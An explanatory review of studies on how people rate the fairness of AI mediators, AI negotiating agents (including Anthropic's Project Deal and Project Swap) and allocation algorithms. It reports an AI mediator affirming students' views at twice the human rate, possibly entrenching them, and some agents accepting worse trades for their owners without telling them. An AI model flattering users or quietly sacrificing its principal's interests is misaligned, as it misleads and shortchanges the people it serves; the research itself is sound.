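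| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Fairness of the AI (1–7) | – | 5.58 | 4.00 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI posted its own counterarguments, although they wrote no more than before. When the AI relayed their messages, they typed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The increase in typing was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, so it is less certain than the fall in the ratings.

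The interviews suggest that the low ratings had a real cause. One senior said of the system, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and juniors described watching the group dismiss their ideas. An evaluator who measured only how much juniors wrote would have considered the relay a modest success and missed this problem, which showed up in the juniors' ratings.

The high ratings for counterarguments are harder to interpret, because about 80 per cent of decisions across the experiment followed the seniors' preference, and Lee and colleagues say the counterarguments left final decisions largely unchanged. Juniors may have valued hearing someone else disagree because it made them feel less alone, a benefit that didn't give them much more influence over the result. Only 12 juniors used each system, so the exact averages could easily change in a larger study.

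### Similar trust, different conversations

An AI system can also affect people before they meet the other side. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked privately with an AI mediator for about ten minutes, and eighteen talked with professional human mediators. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose by 0.67 with the AI and 0.64 with a human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.80 with the AI and 0.73 with a human.

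The conversations themselves differed more. The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. Students' ratings of how much the disputed issues mattered to them rose by 0.20 after they talked to the AI but fell by 0.36 after they talked to a human. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign of entrenchment. This is plausible, because people who are repeatedly told that their wishes are reasonable may become less willing to trade them. But the AI was doing more than flattering students, because it also predicted their preferences with 36 per cent less error than the human mediators did.

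In a follow-up with 22 other students, new instructions reduced the affirmation rate to 16.8 per cent. Trust rose by 0.41, not a significant increase in so small a group. If less agreeable mediators do earn less trust, training a mediator to raise trust ratings could make it more agreeable and its users less flexible. None of the students negotiated afterwards, so the trial can't show which kind of preparation would have led to a fairer settlement.

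### Does feeling included matter anyway?

People may reasonably value feeling included even when they talk no more than before, since some have little to add or would rather listen. In the charity discussions, a member who wrote three messages may have been content with the attention they received, and forcing everyone to write five would not obviously have been fairer. A facilitator that thanks people and accurately repeats their views also benefits them, so one participant's comment that it "made sure everyone was heard" may be accurate.

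*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), a paper on students working together with AI, divides inclusion into participation equity (who gets to speak), affective climate (whether people feel safe and respected) and epistemic equity (whose ideas the group takes up). Praise for a facilitator's inclusivity is mainly evidence about affective climate. On this view, participants can be right about how the group treated them even though the message counts did not change.

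The defence is valid but incomplete, and the charity experiments give it limited support because people felt just as heard without a facilitator. It is also less reassuring where power is unequal. Junior staff gain something if they feel better while senior staff still make the decisions, but a company would mislead them if it advertised the system as giving them more influence.

Whose ideas the group takes up probably matters most of the three for a compromise, but message counts and ratings of feeling heard don't measure it. It also makes the steering result harder to judge. A facilitator that repeats one member's unusual proposal may be giving a lone dissenter the attention a good human facilitator would, but the repetition may also pull the final allocation away from what the group would otherwise have chosen. To tell whether this is fair, researchers would have to track whose proposals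 the facilitator repeats and whose it leaves out, and compare both with what each member wanted before the discussion.

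## Project Deal: people with weaker AI negotiators got worse prices and rated them just as fair

In the charity experiments, people still spoke for themselves and the facilitators joined their conversations. An AI agent that bargains for someone does the talking instead, and that person may see only the result. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade employees' belongings on their behalf. In some of the trading, it secretly gave people a weaker model at random. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that these people got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as others rated theirs. The evidence on prices is fairly good, but the evidence that people saw no unfairness is weaker, mostly because of how Anthropic measured their views.

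### One set of belongings, four markets

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the employee it represented later received a gift card for $100, minus what the agent had spent and plus what it had earned.

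The agents then posted listings on the company's Slack channels, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. One bargained as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the copies differed or which one would count. After seeing their results from all four and answering a survey, they learned that one of the all-Opus markets was the one that counted. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

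Project Deal allows a much cleaner comparison than the Albuquerque court study because many people had both models negotiating for them, with the same belongings and instructions. In the Albuquerque study, different people went to mediation and to trial.

### What the stronger model was worth

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
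| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Run ranked above the other model's run | by 17 of 28 people | 0.345 |

Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, but some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

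Anthropic compares these differences with the median price of $12, and $2.68 is 22 per cent of that. The mean price of $20.05 is a better comparison, because expensive items raise the average gap as well as the average price. The weaker model cost sellers about 13 per cent of the mean price and buyers about 12 per cent. Someone who made five deals would lose about $13, plus the value of the missing deals.

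The estimates are rough. The p-value for sellers implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 cents to $5. Anthropic also cautions that the trades were not random, so if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the figures may overstate their haggling skill.

Any money one side loses on price goes to the other side. If the two price effects can be added together, as Anthropic's calculation assumes, a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer would agree on a price only 23 cents below what two Opus agents would reach. A weak agent therefore loses its user money mainly when the other side has a strong one.

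### A scale on which losses can cancel

Anthropic asked participants how fair each deal was and gave them a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint of 4. A rating of 1 meant that one party had been treated unfairly, and a 7 meant that the other had. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. A 4 on this scale means that a deal favored neither party, not that it was only moderately fair. But an average near 4 doesn't show that the individual deals were rated as balanced, because a 2 and a 6 also average to 4.

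How much this matters depends on what the ends of the scale meant. Anthropic's description fits a scale from "unfair to the seller" to "unfair to the buyer" and one from "unfair to me" to "unfair to the other person" equally well. On the second scale, people who felt cheated both as sellers and as buyers would give low ratings each time, which would lower the average. On the first, they would give one low rating and one high rating, which could cancel out in the average.

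Suppose a lamp's seller will take no less than $10 and its buyer will pay no more than $30. A perfectly informed participant would rate a price of $10 as 1, $20 as 4 and $30 as 7, so each dollar moves her rating by 0.3. Two Opus agents would have agreed on $20, but her Haiku agent sells her lamp for $2.68 less and buys a similar one for $2.45 more.

| Her deal | Price | Rating, 1 = unfair to seller | Rating, 1 = unfair to me |
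|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a lamp | $17.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Buys a lamp | $22.45 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 3.2 |

If the ends of the scale were seller and buyer, a Haiku user could notice every dollar she lost and her average rating would still be almost exactly neutral. The near-identical scores of 4.05 and 4.06 would then be very weak evidence of what participants noticed. If the ends were "me" and "the other person", the same scores are good evidence that Haiku's users didn't feel cheated.

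A seller-to-buyer scale would also hide disagreement. If the seller of the bike thinks $38 was unfair to her and answers 3, while the buyer thinks he overpaid and answers 5, their ratings average 4, which means "fair", although neither of them thinks the deal was fair.

Both problems are easy to fix with the original answers. An analyst can reverse the sellers' ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a high number always means "unfair to me". In the lamp example, the two ratings become 4.8 and 4.7, and the loss is visible again. Reporting the ratings' average distance from 4, in either direction, also helps. Four deals rated 4 have an average distance of zero, while deals rated 2, 6, 2 and 6 have an average distance of 2. Even fair deals will show some distance because people answer carelessly or disagree, so this measure is best used to compare the two models' deals.

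### Did people fail to notice?

Satisfaction ratings don't have this flaw, since a bad deal should lower them whether the person was buying or selling. Opus users were 0.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with one that most survey researchers would consider worth reporting.

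The rankings are similarly inconclusive. Participants ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61 per cent) preferred the Opus result, which is the direction one would expect if people noticed the difference. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to reach the usual threshold of significance. Even if 70 per cent of all such users preferred the stronger model's results, an experiment of this size would detect that preference only about half the time.

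Anthropic writes that the disadvantaged users "didn't seem to notice", which fits the data better than its stronger claim elsewhere that the inequality was "imperceptible".

The deal-by-deal fairness ratings also call for caution because they leave out sales that never happened. These missing deals may have been the weaker model's biggest disadvantage. Haiku users completed about two fewer deals each, a large shortfall given that people in the real market took part in 5.4 on average. Only the questions about whole bundles, which asked for a ranking and a satisfaction rating, could reflect the missing deals. The Albuquerque averages had a related gap because they left out people who refused to settle.

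The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered, they worked for the company whose agents they were judging, and many were getting rid of things they no longer wanted. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached the ranking question and 52 finished the survey. People with more at stake, or less goodwill towards the software, might examine the prices more closely.

But these participants had more information than ordinary users would. They could compare their own results across four markets, whereas someone who sends an agent to buy a used car will see one car at one price. If the difference was hard for participants to spot, it will probably be harder to spot in ordinary use. Anthropic's worry that people may not realise they are losing out is reasonable, even though the experiment doesn't establish it.

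### Is a worse price an unfair one?

Participants may have noticed the prices and still reasonably thought them fair. Used goods have no single correct price, and few people would call a lamp sale unfair because another buyer might have paid $3 more.

A better price for the client can make a deal more or less fair, depending on the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose the seller of the broken bike would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $100. At the $65 Opus got, each gains $35, which is an even split, while at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $62. But if the seller would have accepted $10 and the buyer would have paid at most $66, the even split is $38, and at $65 the seller gains $55 and the buyer $1.

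The experiment came close to having such a benchmark, because Anthropic's interviews asked people what they wanted for their belongings and what they would pay. The researchers used sellers' minimum and asking prices to study aggressive bargaining. If they also had a stated limit from the buyer of each item, they could estimate how each deal divided the gains and compare that with the fairness ratings. The limits would be approximate, because few people know the most they would pay for something as unusual as a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern.

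The unfairness, if there was any, may lie in the unequal representation rather than in any single price. The experiment assigned models by a lottery that gave everyone the same chance, which is fair by most standards. A market in which richer people buy better agents has no such lottery. Ratings of individual deals don't measure whether the representation was fair, and participants could hardly have judged that, since they didn't know the models differed.

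We don't usually consider an agreement unfair just because one side had a better lawyer, but a client can ask about a lawyer's reputation and sit in on the meeting. In Project Deal, people couldn't step in once trading began, and their agents didn't check with them before closing deals. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement in the real world. Giving the agents instructions didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from bargaining aggressively.

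### What negotiators compare a price with

Research on human negotiators suggests that ratings follow prices only loosely. People rarely know the best deal they could have had, so they judge a result against what they hoped for. The psychologist Leigh Thompson reported in 1995 that negotiators with low aspirations felt more successful than those with high aspirations, even when their settlements were identical. In the studies cited by Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, ambitious negotiators did better but felt worse.

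Participants could easily have missed the gap between Opus and Haiku if they judged prices against what they had hoped to get. Each participant gave one interview and so brought the same hopes to all four markets. Suppose a seller would be pleased with $10 for a desk fan. Haiku gets her $12 and Opus gets her $14.68, and she may be content with either. If she had hoped for $20, both would disappoint her. The choice of model makes an obvious difference to how she feels only if her target falls between the two prices.

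The survey could test this explanation. If satisfaction depends on aspirations, sellers who named high asking prices should be less satisfied than other sellers who received the same share of what their item was worth.

How the bargaining goes also affects how people feel about the result. Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2002 that negotiators whose first offer was accepted at once were less satisfied than those who met some resistance, because the quick acceptance made them think about how they could have done better. A seller who asks $40 and gets it immediately may be less happy than one who has to come down to $35.

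For the ruby, this would make feelings a poor guide to how good the deal was. A human seller who asked $40 and reluctantly accepted $35 might well believe she had got the most the buyer would pay. One who asked $60 and was bid up to $65 might wonder whether she should have asked for $80, although she received almost twice as much. Project Deal's sellers did not bargain for themselves, so most of them probably had neither feeling. They also missed what people can learn from haggling, such as how quickly the other side gave way.

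The *Subjective Value Inventory*, which Curhan and his colleagues built to measure such feelings, has sixteen questions, including whether the other side listened to the negotiator's concerns and whether the negotiator lost face. A person whose agent traded overnight has little basis for answering either of these. The questions about the terms still apply, but they are the ones that most require knowing what the other side would have accepted.

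Good feelings after a negotiation matter in their own right, and defenders of subjective value have evidence that the benefits last. In the two-round study by Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, people who felt better after the first round earned more in the second. Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff reported in 2009 that people who felt better about negotiating their job offers were more satisfied with their pay and their job a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had obtained did not predict any of these outcomes.

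Those results concern people who would go on dealing with one another, as the traders at Anthropic would. One participant there asked his agent to be friendly because the other traders were his coworkers and he didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. He may have been willing to lose a few dollars to stay on good terms with them. If so, a high rating would accurately reflect that he got what he wanted.

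Among strangers, satisfaction is more likely to predict whether people keep using the agent. In Project Deal, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. This is useful for the company selling it but bad for the customer with the weaker model. If she is as satisfied as everyone else, she has no reason to switch to a better agent, and the provider gets no complaints from which it could learn that her prices are worse.

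### Other tests of unequal agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired stronger and weaker models in simulated consumer sales and found a much smaller gap than Project Deal did. Buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 per cent more than buyers did when both sides had strong agents, compared with the 12 per cent implied by Project Deal. On a $30,000 car, 2 per cent would be $600. The goods and models differed, so the two percentages are not estimates of the same thing.

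Some weak agents go beyond accepting a small markup and agree to deals that lose them money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models in supply-chain bargaining, where each side has private information. The least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts at a rate of 22.4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the most capable. Removing the penalty for delay made bargaining last longer but did not change this ranking.

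A loss-making contract is a useful test case because the client would have been better off with no deal, so an evaluator can object to it without a theory of fair division. A business owner who reads only a polite summary of the agreement might still rate it highly, but checking it against her costs would immediately reveal the loss.

Model size doesn't always decide the result. In the simulated house sales in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano frequently captured the entire gain as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the scenario gave it the advantage. Many models settled at $225,000 whether their side was strong or weak. In one scenario, that was the buyer's stated target, and the buyer could go up to $235,000. An agent that fixes on a number in its instructions may get a good price through inflexibility or luck. Users therefore can't judge how well a model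 will bargain for them from its general reputation.

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a sequel published in September 2026, used participants' own rankings to test how well AI agents understood their tastes. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and an agent traded it for them after a five-minute chat about what they liked. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Agents fell short mostly because they lacked information about what people wanted, not because they traded badly. When the researchers re-ran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

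According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), the instructions had some effect this time, and agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could get one. Many people would call that fair, but an owner whose agent did this missed out on a book she would have preferred, and she could not know that her agent had made this choice for her unless someone showed her the trades.

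## Provably fair divisions that people rated as unfair

In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated them about as fair as other people rated theirs. People can also give their division a low rating even though it passes a mathematical test of fairness. Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues found this when they tested Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores and goods using algorithms from economics. Some of the people who gave low ratings had misunderstood the division, but others had noticed something that the test doesn't cover.

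### What the proof covers

A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing three goods, and each splits 100 points among the goods to show how much they want each one.

| | Lamp | Case of wine | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben's points | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Ana takes the lamp, Ben takes the rug, and they split the wine. Each gets 50 + 15 = 65 points. Ana values Ben's share at 20 + 15 = 35, and Ben values hers at 35 too, so neither would swap. The Nash bargaining solution is the same division, because no other division gives a larger product of their points.

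Now suppose the middle good is a painting, which they can't split, and Ana gets it. Her share is worth 80 points to her, and Ben's is worth 50 to him. Ben values Ana's share at 20 + 30 = 50, the same as his own, so the division is still envy-free. But Ana has two goods and Ben has one, and he could reasonably call that unfair. Envy-freeness only requires that each person value their own share at least as much as the other's, so it allows one person to end up much happier than another.

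### Splitting snacks and washing dishes

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had 55 people use Spliddit in groups of two to five. Some groups divided the rent or chores of an imaginary flat, and others divided real snacks or the credit for a guessing game that had earned them $10. The mathematical guarantee depended on the task. For example, the rent division was envy-free, while the chore algorithm aimed for workloads that each person considered equal.

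On average, participants rated the fairness of their own result at 5.04 out of 7 and the group's at 4.95. But 30 per cent rated their own result at 4, the neutral midpoint, or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's that low. These participants did not rate the division as fair, but some may have been neutral.

Many participants told interviewers that a fair division should be even in money or in the number of items, whatever people's preferences were. One participant who had done well said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair". That participant separated fairness from personal gain, as an evaluator would want people to do when they rate fairness.

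In the second experiment, 103 people divided chores such as washing dishes, mopping the floor and sorting rubbish, and then did them in a laboratory kitchen. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and 17 had ten minutes to agree among themselves. People rated their own share at 6.0 on average after a discussion and at 4.76 after using Spliddit. The gap was larger when they rated the group's result as a whole.

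The size of that second gap depended on who was rating. People who described themselves as influential in groups strongly favoured the discussed divisions, while those who described themselves as less influential rated the two methods more similarly. Lee and Baykal had also expected people who knew how to program to rate the algorithm more highly. They tended to rate it lower, but the difference was too weak to be reliable.

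Lee and Baykal did not report whether the divisions people reached through discussion would have passed Spliddit's test, so the higher ratings could reflect better divisions or a more agreeable process. Discussion gave people process control and also let them refuse a task. One participant who took the lead said, "I was able to get my pick of tasks". Another, who kept quiet while the others chose, ended up washing the dishes. A third volunteered for a task that turned out badly but still called the result fair, because volunteering had been a free choice. That judgment is correct if free agreement is enough to make a division fair.

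### Explaining the division, then letting people change it

Lee and another group of colleagues then tried to improve Spliddit's ratings in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 71 people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks that they could keep. They rated the division when they first saw it and again after an explanation, which included a diagram of the rules and a table of everyone's points and items. Each person then tried out other divisions on a screen, the group discussed whether to adopt one, and everyone gave a third rating.

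| Average fairness rating (1–7) | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Whole group's result | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

These averages combine two groups that Lee and colleagues report separately. After the explanation, the average fell from 6.50 to 5.89 among people who had first rated their own share a 6 or 7, and rose from 3.56 to 4.04 among the rest. Some of this movement would probably have happened without any explanation, because people who give extreme first answers tend to give more moderate second ones.

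The interviews suggest that the explanation also made some people see the division as fairer and others see it as less fair. One woman had received so many items that she wondered whether the other person had given them up because she was a woman. The table showed that he had only wanted a few particular things. Other people were content until they saw that someone else had received items worth far fewer points. This is close to MacCoun's idea of checking whether people know what happened to them.

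Some complaints may have been justified even by the algorithm's own standard. No method can guarantee envy-freeness when goods can't be split, since two people may both want the only chocolate bar. Choosing the division with the largest product of points guarantees only that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share. A participant could therefore understand the division perfectly and still prefer someone else's snacks.

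Fairness ratings rose most after people had the chance to change the division, although only five of the 23 groups did so. Participants in the other groups also thought the result was fair by the end, so much of the rise probably came from higher ratings for an unchanged division. The fair process effect could explain this, but so could what people learned, since seventeen participants said that trying the alternatives had shown them the limits of what any division could achieve. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the last stage always combined the on-screen trials with a discussion.

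Showing people the points also made some of them less willing to depart from the algorithm's division. In one group, a person with a single item wanted to give it to another member who valued it more and was happy to accept. When a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the group left the division as it was. Seven participants found it hard to say they were dissatisfied when, judging by their own points, they had done well.

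### Who was wrong?

A proof that a division is envy-free applies only to the points people typed in. Ben might value the goods at 50, 30 and 20, as Ana does, but mix up the first and third sliders and enter 20, 30 and 50. If Ana then gets the first good, Ben gets the third and they split the wine equally, his share is worth 35 points by his real values and hers is worth 65. The software would still report that neither envies the other.

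Spliddit's chore page made it easy for people to misstate their preferences. It picked one task as a baseline and asked people how many times they would do another task to avoid doing it once. Lee and Baykal found that some people expressed a strong dislike with a number like two and others with a number like ten, which skewed the division for the whole group. Some participants also entered false preferences on purpose, to improve their chances or to help someone else.

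People's stated priorities can also change within an hour or so. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), participants played a seller arguing online with a buyer over a basketball jersey. Beforehand, the sellers divided 100 points among four issues, such as avoiding a refund and getting a bad review removed, knowing that their bonus depended on winning the issues they marked as important. Yet when they stated their priorities again afterwards, the average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. Perhaps they hadn't known what they wanted, or the argument changed it. Either way, a benchmark based on the first set of points could rate a settlement differently from one based on the second.

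Even accurate points omit some things that people consider relevant to fairness.

- Need: one participant in the 2019 study wanted a particular snack for a flight, and another thought that this was a good reason for her to have it. The points showed how much she wanted it but not why.
- Generosity: Spliddit's algorithms assume that people want as much as possible for themselves, but some participants preferred to give way to an older person or to someone short of money.
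- Strength of feeling: everyone dividing goods gets the same number of points, so a person who hardly cares about any of them has as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

An AI mediator that reads people's reasons could take the flight into account, which is an advantage over a page of sliders. But its division would no longer be provably fair, because no theorem covers a language model's judgement about whose reason is better.

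The participants were sometimes wrong too. Several felt sorry for someone who had received items that they would have disliked, but changed their minds when they saw from the table that the person had asked for those items. An evaluator who gets a low rating should therefore check whether people still give it once they know what everyone wanted. If the complaint disappears, it probably came from a false belief about the others. A complaint that remains may be about need or equal numbers of items, or it may come from someone who tried to manipulate the division and failed.

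### The same decision under two labels

People may also have rated Spliddit's divisions lower because a computer produced them. The chore experiment can't show whether this happened, since the two methods differed in who decided, how they decided and what people received. Other researchers have tested for this effect by describing the same decision and changing only who made it. Their results suggest that in 2026 people still rate decisions lower when an algorithm makes them, at least for AI judges, but that the difference is small or absent in some other settings.

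Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) was an early and influential test. In September 2016, 228 Americans each read about one workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm and rated how fair it was to the worker.

| Decision | Manager (1–7) | Algorithm (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 |
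| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The first two differences are not statistically significant, while the last two are very large. Participants said that a computer lacked the intuition to recognise a good applicant and could not judge a tone of voice. That was a reasonable view of most software in 2016 but is much less reasonable now. Participants therefore gave low ratings partly because they expected the algorithm to do the job badly.

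In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a smaller gap for public decisions. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to a school and placing refugees. On a seven-point scale, decisions by an official averaged 4.89 and decisions by an algorithm alone 4.64. Decisions by officials who consulted the algorithm but always did their own analysis too had the highest average, 5.20. Participants expected the official and the algorithm to be about equally accurate, so doubts about accuracy don't seem to explain why they rated the algorithm lower. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also review studies that found the opposite, including a 2020 study in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee.

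Two studies show that people still rate legal decisions lower when they think AI made them. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people read a legal decision and were told different things about who had made it. They rated it significantly lower for procedure and personal treatment when they thought an AI judge had made it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that 7,651 participants also considered machine decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration less fair than human ones.

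Labelling the allocator as an AI or a human made no detectable difference to fairness ratings when German students received real course topics. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, used the same matching algorithm in 39 university courses. Lecturers told some classes that an AI would allocate the topics and told others that they would do it themselves, then paused for a few minutes to make this believable. Among 329 students, average fairness on a five-point scale was 3.66 to 3.78 with the AI label and 3.77 to 3.79 with the human one. The data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. Telling students that the process was fair didn't raise the ratings either.

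The students' fairness ratings instead followed how favourable they found their topic, even when they were rating the procedure, which was the same for everyone. A student annoyed by the whole exercise may have given both the topic and the procedure low marks, since the two questions were in the same survey. Still, the ratings look like a failure of discriminant validity, because students judged the procedure by the topic it gave them.

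The studies of judges and topic allocation may have given different results because a prison sentence matters far more than a seminar presentation. The students had also experienced the process, while most participants in the other studies only read about one. Experience seems to matter in mediation. Park (2025) reports in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* that 1,000 participants in a web-based experiment on court mediation were sceptical of AI at first, but much less so after they had taken part and read the settlement proposal. Their freedom to refuse the proposal may also have reduced their scepticism.

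Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment in which either a person or an algorithm redistributed participants' earnings. More than 60 per cent said in advance that they preferred the algorithm, but participants rated the decisions made by people more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness.

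It is sometimes reasonable to rate a decision lower because it carries an AI label. Someone may reasonably believe that a human should answer for a prison sentence, and that belief belongs in a rating of procedural fairness. The lower rating is harder to justify for distributive fairness, because the terms of a settlement are the same whoever wrote them. An evaluator who has measured the label's effect can correct for it. Suppose an AI mediator's settlements average 5.0 and a human mediator's average 5.2, but the AI label alone lowers ratings by 0.3. Under a human's name, the AI's settlements would have averaged about 5.3.

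Developers can also remove the penalty without improving the decision. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the gap closed when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

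This question already arises in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* describes a system that analyses relatively small, simple cases without live witnesses and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the award. The article acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but predicts that they will be especially careful. If people rate a brief review as highly as a thorough one, their ratings can't show which prediction is right. The association could test this by giving arbitrators practice cases with deliberate errors in the drafts and counting how many errors they correct.

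## Political answers rated by both sides: is "fair" any different from "I approve"?

The German students who liked their seminar topic rated the allocation procedure as fairer. Stray and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether people separate fairness from approval. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to contested political questions and released the ratings as the PARETO dataset. Fairness and approval ratings were positively correlated. On average, people rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both sides.

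A developer who wanted to call a group statement fair would ask its readers much the same questions as these raters were asked. The answers are not compromises in the full sense, though, since two people can approve of the same summary of the carbon-tax debate without agreeing on a tax.

### Seven statements about each answer

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and student debt. For each issue they used ten questions that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Every question got eight short answers. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer that argued for the policy, one against it and one that was balanced. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the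 trade-offs, without choosing a side.

Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. Five statements were about the answer: it summarised the issue well, the participant approved of it, it was fair, it included the participant's view, and it was biased against that view. The other two were about trusting the AI and using it again. Each participant gave 28 ratings, for a total of 208,152.

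After Stray and colleagues reversed the scores for bias, all the statements correlated positively with one another, at levels they describe as moderate to strong. The bias statement had the weakest correlations. The researchers attribute this to its reversed wording, since people find such questions harder to answer. But it is also the only statement that names a fault, so part of the difference may come from how people judge bias rather than from the wording.

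They conclude that the statements all measure one thing, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval of AI responses". In earlier research on news, readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty were also so closely correlated that they seemed to reflect a single overall impression.

This is a problem for discriminant validity. If fairness ratings mostly repeat approval, a developer who reports both has little more evidence than one who reports approval alone. But the correlations don't prove that they do, since a clear and careful answer deserves high ratings on both. The statements also appeared together on one screen, and people in a hurry tend to rate every statement similarly. A better test needs a case in which fairness and approval should move in opposite directions.

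### Rating an argument for your own side

The one-sided answers can show whether raters distinguish fairness from approval. A supporter of gun control may well prefer an answer that argues only for gun control, but she should be able to see that a balanced answer treats the debate more fairly. If she distinguishes the two ideas, she should approve of the balanced answer less than the one-sided one but rate it as fairer.

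Approval fell from about 0.75 to just under 0.70, but average agreement that the answer was fair barely changed. If anything, it fell by up to 2 per cent.

Participants did distinguish the two statements a little. They approved of balanced answers somewhat less than answers that favored their own side, but rated the two almost equally fair. They seem to have given answers credit for being balanced, but only enough to offset their preference for their own side. An evaluator who looked at only one side's fairness ratings would still conclude that the two kinds of answer were equally fair.

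Participants' written comments separated fairness from approval much better than their ratings did. Stray and colleagues had a language model sort the comments by the reasons people gave. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66 per cent praised its balance and only 10 per cent praised it for agreeing with them. Among those who liked a one-sided answer, the figures were 14 and 36 per cent. Many participants evidently noticed the balance, even though their fairness scores hardly showed it.

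Some people may sincerely think a one-sided answer is fair because the other side has no case. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". That complaint is sometimes correct, since giving equal space to strong evidence and a baseless claim is unfair to the people with the evidence. It has less force here because the researchers chose disputes about values.

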